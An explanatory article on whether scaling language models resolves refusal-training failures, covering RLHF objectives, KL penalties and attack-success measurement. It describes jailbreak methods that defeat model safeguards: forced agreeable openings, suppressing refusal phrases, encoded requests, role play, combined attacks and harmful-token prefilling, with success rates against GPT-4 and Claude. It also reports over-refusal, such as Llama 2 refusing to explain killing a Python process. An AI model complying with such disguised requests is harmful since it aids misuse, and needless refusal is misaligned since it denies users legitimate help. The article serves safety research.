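# Why scaling up models may not resolve safety failures in refusal training

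## How models are trained to refuse and what scaling means

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Part of this training, called refusal training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. It works most of the time, but people still find jailbreaks, inputs that get a safety-trained model to do what it was trained to refuse. Developers have kept scaling their models, which means giving them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), more training data and more computing power for training. Many abilities improve with scale, but researchers have disagreed since at least 2022 about whether refusal does too.

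### From predicted text to refusals

The training method behind chat assistants goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). InstructGPT had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in its further training on human data. That training did not aim at harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic added a second set of human judgements, drawn from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers.

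Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023, is the easiest model to follow through every stage of training. It is old, but *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports data counts and settings that makers of closed models seldom publish.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text. Meta left toxic material in the text, partly because models pretrained on less filtered text later needed fewer safety examples. The model can learn from whatever is in the text, and pretraining doesn't reward refusals, so later stages have to train it to recognize when to refuse.

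In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers to given prompts. Meta's annotators wrote the prompts and answers for 27,540 examples. The model learns to refuse from some of these examples, for which the annotators wrote prompts likely to draw out unsafe behaviour and safe replies to them. Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting these safety demonstrations after a few thousand because the model's own safe replies were often more detailed than the annotators'.

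From then on the annotators chose between answers. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw two answers from variants of the model and marked the better one. Meta gathered about 1.4 million of these comparisons and used them, together with public data, to train reward models, which score an answer roughly as a human judge would. The basic training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

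where $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. A detailed answer to a dangerous question is both helpful and unsafe, and Bai and colleagues had found that a model trained mainly to judge one quality did much worse than chance on the other. Meta's safety data was also less informative than one would expect from the number of comparisons, because only 18% of them paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. In 35%, both answers were unsafe, and the annotator could only pick the less bad one.

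Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains the chat model to earn high scores. Meta at first sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score and trained on it, a method called rejection sampling. Later it added an algorithm that trains the model directly to raise its score minus a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the reference model, an earlier version of itself. Meta used the safety score instead of the helpfulness score for prompts it had tagged as risky and for any answer whose safety score fell below 0.15. From this stage on, a refusal can score higher than a helpful answer. The 0.15 threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test set.

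Bai and colleagues reasoned that a model can score well on harmful prompts by doing little more than recognising them and saying that it can't answer, whereas being helpful takes skill at the task. Their early models became overcautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. This was partly because annotators on the harmfulness task had picked the *more* harmful of two answers, so the models learned what to avoid without seeing what a good reply to a harmful request looks like.

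Developers have since changed the later stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models trained with instruction tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Neither of the last two steps needs a learned reward model. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, direct preference optimization trains the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses fixed rules to check an answer. The amounts of data have also changed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives about 2.1 million instruction examples and 150,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in that mix, supplies 10,957 of the instruction examples, or about 0.5%.

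Because the makers of Olmo 3 released the model at each stage of training, outsiders can see where its refusals come from. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter version harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. After pretraining, 39.0% of its answers were unsafe. The figure was 3.0% after instruction tuning and 3.9% at the end of training. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, it fell from 35.4% to 4.8%, then rose to 9.8%. In this model, at least, instruction tuning produced nearly all of the reduction in unsafe answers, and the later stages reversed some of it.

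### Two ways to fail

A model with refusal training can fail by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. For example, Llama 2 once declined to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, saying it could not help anyone harm a living being. The example comes from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 models with public weights.

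In the audit, over-refusal and harmful compliance did not trade off neatly, so one number cannot stand for both. The correlation between them was −0.032, which is close to zero, although with only 21 models a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. On the OR-Bench benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of the toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless prompts but complied with 29.71% of the toxic ones.

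A model that refused everything would have a perfect record on harmful requests, so anyone who wants to know whether larger models are safer has to measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Harmful compliance is the less reliable measurement. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the answers. Across models, the over-refusal rates the judges assigned correlated at 0.990, but the harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356.

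### Jailbreaks and how to count them

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. Their attacker can use only the chat window. They labeled each outcome by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The unclear label includes cases where the model did not understand the input. This matters when comparing models of different sizes, because a small model that cannot understand a disguised request will look safe without having refused anything.

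An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing the model's answers. Wei and colleagues simulated one by counting a request as broken if any of 28 attacks worked on it. They used 32 harmful requests based on the developers' red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. The best single attack succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude v1.3, both leading models in early 2023. The simulated attacker succeeded on all 32 requests with both models.

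These percentages are attack success rates: the share of requests, or test cases, on which an attack gets the unwanted behaviour. Usually a request counts as broken if any one of up to $K$ attempts succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, spell out what follows. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

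$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p$ is 1%, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time. The chance of success rises because the attacker repeats the attack, even though the attack itself is no better.

Real models behave somewhat like this. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B once each, without a jailbreak, the success rate was 0%. When they asked for 100 answers to each unaltered request, it was 100% by one judging method and 50% by another. The first method counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second used a language model to rate how specific and convincing each answer was. The 50% figure is far above zero but may still be too high, because some answers were incoherent or off topic, and picking the best of 100 gives a judge many chances to err.

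A success rate therefore means little without knowing how hard the attacker tried and who judged the results. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken careless use of these rates to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They argue that two rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate comparable quantities. That means stating what counts as success, which requests the test draws on, and what resources and information the attacker has. Some measures account for the attacker's effort. Touvron and colleagues at Meta tracked how many prompts per person per hour drew a violating answer from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, with the model's size unchanged, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45, which means the time a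 tester needed for each success rose from about half an hour to more than two hours.

### What grows when a model grows

Scaling here means increasing a model's parameters, its pretraining data, or its training compute, which is the amount of calculation that training takes. These quantities can change separately, although compute rises with both parameters and data.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses after training to answer a prompt, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning first. Latif and colleagues isolated its effect with Qwen3, a model family whose reasoning mode users can switch on and off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes they tested: from 47.1% to 52.8% at 0.6 billion parameters, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4 billion and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. The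 increase at 8 billion could be due to chance. The drop from the smallest model to the larger ones is much bigger than any effect of the reasoning mode, but the comparison can't show that size caused it, because only the two larger models ran in a compressed numerical format and safety training was not held fixed across sizes.

Developers can also scale up safety training alone. Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples constant and raised the number of safety examples in steps from none to about 100,000. Safety scores from Meta's own reward models improved markedly, and average helpfulness scores did not fall. False refusals became more common. They stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% with all the safety data included, but were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had picked because they look dangerous.

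A "small" and a "large" model rarely differ in only one of these quantities. Two models in the Llama 2-Chat family, which share a developer and a technical report, differ as follows.

| | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| Pretraining data | 2 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
| Pretraining time on graphics processors | 184,320 hours | 1,720,320 hours |
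| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Source of the answers used in rejection sampling | the 70B model | its own |

Training penalized the larger model half as much as the smaller one for each unit of distance from its reference model, and the smaller model learned from answers the larger one had produced. If the two turned out equally safe, size might make no difference, or the small model might have learned to refuse from the large one's answers. Comparisons between models from different companies or different years are even harder to interpret.

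The question is whether refusal failures vanish, shrink, stay the same or change as the model grows while the safety method is held fixed. They vanish if, beyond some size, an attacker with a stated budget never succeeds. They shrink if the success rate falls without reaching zero, or if each success takes more effort. They change if old jailbreaks stop working while new ones appear, which an average over a fixed list of attacks could miss. Holding the method fixed means using the same procedure and safety data at every size. The comparison also measures over-refusal, so that a larger model doesn't count as safer just because it refuses more.

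There are three main positions on whether scaling resolves refusal failures. Wei and colleagues argue that scaling alone will not remove them because they stem partly from the training objective and partly from mismatched generalization, where safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle. The opposing case draws on Bai and colleagues, who found that larger preference models (their term for reward models) got better at judging helpfulness and harmlessness at the same time. Al Hasan and Biswas hold that the training after pretraining shapes refusal more than size does. In their audit, refusal behaviour was similar across sizes within a model family but differed widely between families.

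## The argument that the training objective is at fault

Wei and colleagues attribute one group of jailbreaks to training a chat model towards several goals at once: predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These goals are largely compatible on most prompts, but some prompts make the safety goal conflict with the other two. Wei and colleagues call the resulting failure "competing objectives". To refuse such a prompt, the model would have to disobey a harmless-looking instruction or write something that almost never follows in ordinary text. Earlier training penalized both heavily, so the model often complies.

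The paper describes two versions of the attack. The first instructs the model to open its answer in an agreeable way. Developers train models not to refuse harmless instructions, so the model follows this one. A refusal would then be an odd continuation, which pretraining makes improbable. The second uses an instruction that makes the few phrases refusals depend on less likely. The answer then probably opens in some other way, and ordinary text rarely reverses itself after that.

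Wei and colleagues argue that the root cause is the training objective, the quantity that training tries to maximize. Their example is the objective OpenAI published for InstructGPT, which they assume GPT-4 is based on. On this view, a bigger model would not fix the problem, because its developers would still train it to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

### The InstructGPT objective

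In its reinforcement learning stage, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* sets out, OpenAI maximized

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the model's answer. The model being trained gives this answer probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and the reference model gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over prompts and the model's own answers in the first part, and over passages $z$ of pretraining text in the second.

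The first term, $r(x,y)$, is the reward model's score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. Its logarithm is positive when the model has become more likely than the reference model to give an answer. The average of this logarithm over the model's answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. The last term is large when the model still predicts pretraining text well, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term.

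OpenAI added the KL penalty so that the model would not learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without such a penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward is perfect. In practice, the text becomes less fluent and more repetitive. OpenAI added the pretraining term because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at several public language benchmarks. Mixing in pretraining text recovered much of the lost performance. Raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ instead reduced the reward a lot and never fully restored performance on two of the benchmarks.

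Wei and colleagues argue that the training objective creates a lasting trade-off. Even during safety training, it also rewards the model for staying close to an earlier model and for predicting text, so the model can end up favouring these over refusing.

Wei and colleagues describe the penalty as a distance from the base model (the model straight after pretraining), but InstructGPT's reference model had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. This difference matters if the demonstrations included refusals. In Olmo 3, instruction tuning produced nearly all of the reduction in unsafe answers, so a penalty for moving away from the instruction-tuned model would help preserve its refusals of direct harmful requests. The penalty works against safety only on prompts where the reference model tends to comply.

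The conflict between obeying and refusing is in the reward. When training InstructGPT, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user, even when the user asked for something potentially harmful. It prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. When researchers explicitly told InstructGPT to produce toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Adjusting $\beta$ or $\gamma$ would not change which answers the reward favours.

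### From the objective to the odds of complying

Setting $\gamma$ to zero, as OpenAI did for some of its models, makes it possible to write down the best policy exactly. For a single prompt, the objective is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so it can go inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

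The denominator looks like a probability distribution except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z$, gives one that does:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training can't change $\log Z$, which depends only on the reference model and the reward. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

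Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Each answer starts with its probability under the reference model, and training multiplies that by a factor that grows with the answer's score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an answer with zero probability at the start will still have zero after training. Every other answer keeps some probability, however badly it scores, because the factor is always positive.

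To compare complying with refusing, suppose for simplicity that all compliant answers to a prompt get one score and all refusals another. Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap, the refusal's score minus the compliant answer's. Dividing one probability by the other cancels $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{comply})}{\pi^*(\text{refuse})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{comply})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse})}\times e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

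The following numbers are invented, with $\beta=1$.

| Situation | Reference odds of complying | Reward gap | Odds of complying after training | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 4 to 1 | 5 | 0.027 to 1 | 2.6% |
| Same request, in a context where refusals are very rare | 10,000 to 1 | 5 | 67 to 1 | 98.5% |
| That context, with a larger reward gap | 10,000 to 1 | 12 | 0.061 to 1 | 5.8% |

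The jump from 2.6% to 98.5% shows the competing-objectives argument in its strongest form. The reward model still correctly scores the refusal higher, by the same margin as before, and training has found the best policy available under the objective. The model still complies nearly every time because the context makes refusal so unlikely under the reference model that a margin of 5 can't offset it.

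A gap of 12 is a lot to require of a reward model when $\beta$ is 1. OpenAI trained its reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. A gap of 5 then means a predicted chance of about 99.3% that a person would prefer the refusal, and a gap of 12 means about 99.9994%.

### What size can change

If a developer trains a model ten times larger in the same way, the objective keeps all its terms and the same formula applies. To that extent, Wei and colleagues are right that scaling doesn't remove the conflict. But the formula depends on the reference odds and the reward gap, and both can change with model size.

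The reference odds of refusal could move in either direction with scale. A larger model predicts text more accurately, which might make refusal even rarer in the contexts that attackers set up. But it might also be better at recognizing those contexts as attacks, and learn from instruction tuning to refuse in them. A larger reward model might recognize a harmful answer that a smaller one misses, which would widen the reward gap between refusing and answering. Bai and colleagues' finding that larger preference models judge harmlessness better supports this possibility. The gap wouldn't have to grow very fast, since an increase of $2.3\beta$ cancels the effect of an attacker making the reference odds ten times worse.

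The training objective supports the claim that the conflict remains at every model size, but not the stronger claim that the failures remain as bad. The conflict could remain while failures become too rare to matter. With a gap of 30, the probability of compliance in the 10,000-to-1 context would be about one in a billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that more data and scale cannot fix these vulnerabilities, but the formula supports this only in the sense that the probability never reaches exactly zero.

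The KL penalty seems less to blame at realistic values of $\beta$. Meta used a weight of 0.01 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. At that weight, a gap of 0.12 in the training reward has the same effect as a gap of 12 at $\beta=1$. If training had reached the best policy everywhere, even a slight preference for refusal would have outweighed reference odds of 10,000 to 1 against it. Yet jailbreaks still work on Llama 2-Chat. So in those contexts, either the reward hardly favoured refusal or training stopped far short of the best policy. Both are plausible, since a training run is finite and the model learns only from the prompts it gets and the answers it samples. In either case, the fault would lie less with the penalty than with what the training covered.

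### The 2023 tests

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including the unmodified request as a control and deliberately weakened versions of some attacks. They took 16 of their 32 curated requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and the other 16 from Anthropic's red-teaming data. These requests made a demanding test because the developers had used examples like them to guide safety training.

To check that the attacks did not depend on those 32 requests, the researchers had GPT-4 write a larger set and kept the 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked plainly. They did not look at this set until they had collected the data. Because they labeled every output by hand, about 5,500 of them, they tested only the three best methods on the larger set. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of the held-out requests with GPT-4 and on 99% with Claude v1.3.

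One of those three, a role-play jailbreak then popular online, worked on 86% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. Claude refused even a harmless request made within the same role play, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. That training blocked the role-play jailbreak but not the other two methods, which still worked on 87% and 89% of the requests with Claude.

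These totals show that the models were easy to break, but they give little evidence of the cause, because the best methods combined several weaknesses. The evidence for competing objectives comes from two ablations, tests that remove one ingredient of an attack and keep the rest. On the curated requests with GPT-4, the attack that exploits an answer's opening succeeded 22% of the time with an agreeable opening and 6% with a neutral one. The attack on refusal phrases succeeded 25% of the time, and 0% when the researchers reversed its instructions to encourage refusal.

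The weakened versions are about as long and as unusual as the originals, but they lack the conflict between following the instruction and refusing. Without that conflict, most or all of the effect disappears. If the attacks worked only because the prompts looked unfamiliar, the weakened versions should have worked about as well.

With only 32 requests, the counts are small. The first comparison, 7 successes against 2, could be due to chance. The second, 8 against 0, is much harder to attribute to chance. On Claude v1.3, the opening attack failed on every request with either opening, so it provides no support there. The attack on refusal phrases succeeded on 16% of requests, and its reversed version succeeded on none.

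Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models, and they acknowledge that their evidence for blaming the training objective is indirect. The ablations show that GPT-4 was vulnerable to prompts that set instructions against refusals, but not that a KL penalty or a pretraining term caused the vulnerability. A model trained without either could behave the same way if it had learned both to obey and to refuse. As evidence that size doesn't help, they note that the same jailbreak principles work on GPT-3 and GPT-4, though the specific prompts need changes.

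### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares the 7-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, before and after safety training. It finds that the training mainly changed how the models begin their answers.

Llama 2-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases. Those openings accounted for most of its safety. The base model of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its answers were forced to begin with a refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A base model has already learned from its training text to continue a refusal once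 it has begun.

Qi and colleagues then took harmful answers to the same instructions and compared the probabilities that the safety-trained model and its base model assigned to each token. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that, so safety training had little influence on an answer beyond its opening. Llama 2-Chat produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it was given the first forty.

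This fits the account of competing objectives closely. Wei and colleagues had supposed that a model seldom refuses after an agreeable opening because pretraining makes such a reversal unlikely, and the token-by-token comparison shows that safety training does little to change that. The KL penalty may also encourage this pattern. It adds up over the tokens of an answer, so changing only the first few can earn the reward for refusing while keeping the penalty small. Qi and colleagues describe this as using most of a KL "budget" on the opening.

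The objective does not require such shallow training, however. The formula for the best policy applies at every point in an answer, so wherever the reward favours turning back over carrying on, the best policy raises the odds of turning back by the same factor, $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The small differences that Qi and colleagues measured at later tokens suggest that training never taught the model to turn back there. They say the likely reason is that people who write demonstrations don't naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so training rarely corrects what would come after one.

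They tested this by training Llama 2-Chat further on 256 examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. When the model's answer was started with five harmful tokens, the rate of harmful output fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with forty tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. A different attack, which searches automatically for text that makes compliance likely, still succeeded on 18.4% of the 330 instructions, down from 36.5%. The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The new examples greatly reduced the weakness without a change in model size, but the researchers didn't test whether the weakness varies with size.

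Later work suggests that models have less trouble recognizing harmful answers than acting on that recognition. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state still distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones well into an answer, and more clearly as the answer goes on. The signal is strongest when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this rather than new measurements of the leading models.

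### Behaviour that keeps some probability

If the reference model gives a harmful answer any probability, the optimal policy under a KL penalty still gives it some. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, even a small remaining probability is enough for an attacker to elicit that answer.

They give every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

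$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

$P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone has entered a prompt. The theorem has three assumptions:

- $\alpha$ is greater than zero.
- The ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved, with an average score no higher than some negative number, whatever the prompt.
- The two components are distinguishable. Each further sentence typical of $P_-$ is likelier under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by an average log ratio of more than some positive number $d$.

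Under these assumptions, for any margin $\varepsilon$ above zero, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score to within $\varepsilon$ of the ill-behaved component's ceiling, or below it. Its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The reasoning is again Bayesian. Text typical of the ill-behaved component is evidence for that component, so each sentence of it multiplies the component's weight in the mixture by about $e^d$. The weight starts at $\alpha$ and soon dominates. Since the prompt length needed depends on the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, safety training that makes bad behaviour much rarer gives little protection. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $d$ at 5 to 20. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, these ranges give prompts of roughly one to seven sentences.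 Making the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer would add less than one and a half sentences.

If the assumptions hold, scaling could at most lengthen the prompt an attacker needs, because the theorem doesn't depend on the model's size. The other defences that Wolf and colleagues analyse also only lengthen the prompt. For instance, choosing the best of $n$ answers adds $\log n$ inside the brackets. They conjecture that training with human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, which could help the attacker. In their experiments, $d$ was about five times larger for a model trained this way than for a pretrained one.

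The theorem assumes that the bad behaviour belongs to a component of the model that stays bad after every possible prompt. This is a stronger condition than the model showing the behaviour with some probability, which is nearly how Wolf and colleagues summarize it. The theorem would not apply to a model that reliably refused after exactly the kind of text that distinguishes the ill-behaved component, because either that component would not stay bad or the text would not distinguish it. There is little evidence on whether real models come close to meeting these assumptions. Nobody can extract a model's true components, so Wolf and colleagues used versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned to show a behaviour as stand-ins. The behaviours were agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are quite different from answering a forbidden request. Within those limits, the prediction was accurate, as the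 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat lost its trained behaviour after about three sentences, the number the fitted values implied.

The theorem also covers only what prompts can do to a model with fixed weights, so it doesn't cover separate filters or methods that adjust the model's internal state while it answers.

### Whether developers still use these terms

The InstructGPT objective dates from 2022. Its pretraining term is absent from the reinforcement learning objectives in *Olmo 3* and *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the 2025 reports on two families of open-weight models. The makers of the leading closed models don't publish their objectives.

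Developers differ on whether to use the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training models to reason at length, drops it on the grounds that such a model is supposed to move far from where it started. Olmo 3's developers also left it out, calling this common practice, and saw no resulting instability or over-optimization. DeepSeek kept the penalty but varied its strength by subject, with little or none for mathematics. Its reinforcement learning stage combines training on reasoning, tool use and human preferences, but the report doesn't state how strong the penalty is for human preferences.

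The penalty also appears in other forms. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives its method, which Olmo 3's developers use in the stage before reinforcement learning, from the same formula for the best policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the penalized objective as standard, whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checking answers against rules. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the maximum reward that any method can gain for a given KL distance and tests the result on safety data. Picking the best of several answers came close to that limit, so a better algorithm has little room to gain more reward at the same distance.

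If a developer sets $\beta$ to zero, the formula no longer applies, and the best policy depends only on the reward, not on the reference odds. In theory, this removes the part of Wei and colleagues' argument that depends on the penalty.

In practice the earlier model still matters, because training starts from it and stops after a limited number of steps. *FIPO* (2026) cites an earlier analysis by the same team that found reinforcement learning left the model's output distribution unchanged in over 98% of generation steps and changed it only at a few critical tokens. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), reinforcement learning also degrades a model's earlier abilities more slowly than supervised fine-tuning does, and the KL distance from the starting model predicts how much the model forgets under either method. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports similar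 results for models trained on several tasks in turn. None of these studies measured jailbreaks, but they give no reason to think that habits from pretraining disappear once the penalty is removed.

Dropping the penalty may even weaken refusals. If a model learned to refuse during instruction tuning and a later stage rewards only correct answers, the penalty is one of the few things that would preserve the refusals. The later stages of Olmo 3's training fit this pattern because they reversed some of the gain from instruction tuning, but Latif and colleagues did not train a version with the penalty for comparison.

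The conflict between obeying and refusing doesn't depend on either term. DeepSeek scores answers to general requests with a reward model that uses separate criteria for each prompt. Anyone who trains a model that way still has to decide how heavily to penalize an answer for ignoring a harmless instruction and for helping with a crime.

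## The argument that capabilities outgrow safety training

Wei and colleagues would still expect jailbreaks even if developers removed every conflict between obeying and refusing. They attribute a separate group of jailbreaks to mismatched generalization, where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training doesn't cover.

In pretraining, the model learns to read many kinds of text, including different languages, ciphers, computer formats and writing styles. Instruction tuning then teaches it to do what a prompt asks, and this carries over to forms of text that the annotators never used. Safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, but from far fewer and less varied examples. If refusing carries over to fewer forms of text than following instructions does, the model will understand and answer harmful requests in some forms.

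Encoded text is the clearest example of capabilities outgrowing safety training, because a model can learn to read an encoding from pretraining text, but safety annotators are unlikely to write in it. Wei and colleagues also list translation, rewording that avoids words that signal a harmful request, unusual output formats, and prompts that mix a request with unrelated tasks.

### Why a larger model could have a wider gap

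A disguised request gets a harmful answer only if the model understands it and then doesn't refuse. The success rate is therefore

$$u\times c$$

where $u$ is the share of disguised requests that the model understands and $c$ is the share of those that it complies with. More parameters and more pretraining data tend to raise $u$. They add no safety examples, so nothing guarantees that $c$ will fall. Suppose $c$ stays at one third while $u$ rises from 10% to 100%. The success rate rises from about 3% to 33%, although the model is just as likely as before to refuse a request it understands.

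This can happen only once for any one disguise, since $u$ can't exceed 100%. So scaling will keep making things worse only if larger models keep learning to read new disguises. Wei and colleagues expected that they would. GPT-4 gave unclear answers to 62% of requests written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, and Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow such requests reliably.

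They also warned that the number of forms of attack to defend against could grow combinatorially. An attacker who can use any of ten disguises, alone or together, has 1,023 options, and an eleventh disguise raises that to 2,047. In a small test on one open model, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) found that combining techniques increased the number of harm categories in which the attack worked from one to five, out of seven.

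Developers can't write safety examples for every combination, but they wouldn't need to if refusal generalized well enough. A model that had learned what makes a request harmful might refuse it in any form it could read. Larger models might be better at this, in which case scaling would lower $c$ while raising $u$. Wei and colleagues claim only that more data and larger models don't *guarantee* that safety training will generalize as broadly as capabilities do. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does in practice.

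### GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4

Their own evidence on size comes from running the same attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller OpenAI model released two weeks before GPT-4. The table shows some results for the 32 curated requests. Every response that was neither compliant nor unclear was a refusal.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 complied | GPT-3.5 unclear | GPT-4 complied | GPT-4 unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 3% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
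| Request and answer both in a common text encoding | 3% | 91% | 34% | 0% |
| Only the request in the encoding | 0% | 47% | 9% | 3% |
| Only the answer in the encoding | 0% | 91% | 6% | 0% |
| Several weaknesses combined | 3% | 97% | 94% | 3% |
| Role play | 97% | 0% | 75% | 6% |
| Request for a particular genre of text | 3% | 0% | 38% | 16% |

GPT-4 was much more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to encoded requests and to the combined attack, which also uses the encoding. It was less vulnerable to role play. The success rate of the role-play attack in the table fell from 97% to 75%, and that of another fell from 66% to 0%. Of all 30 methods, including the unmodified request, 17 succeeded more often on GPT-4 and 10 succeeded less often. That count depends heavily on the choice of attacks, since seven of the 17 use the same encoding. Still, some weaknesses disappeared in the larger model while others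 got worse. An attacker who could try every method would have succeeded on all 32 requests with either model.

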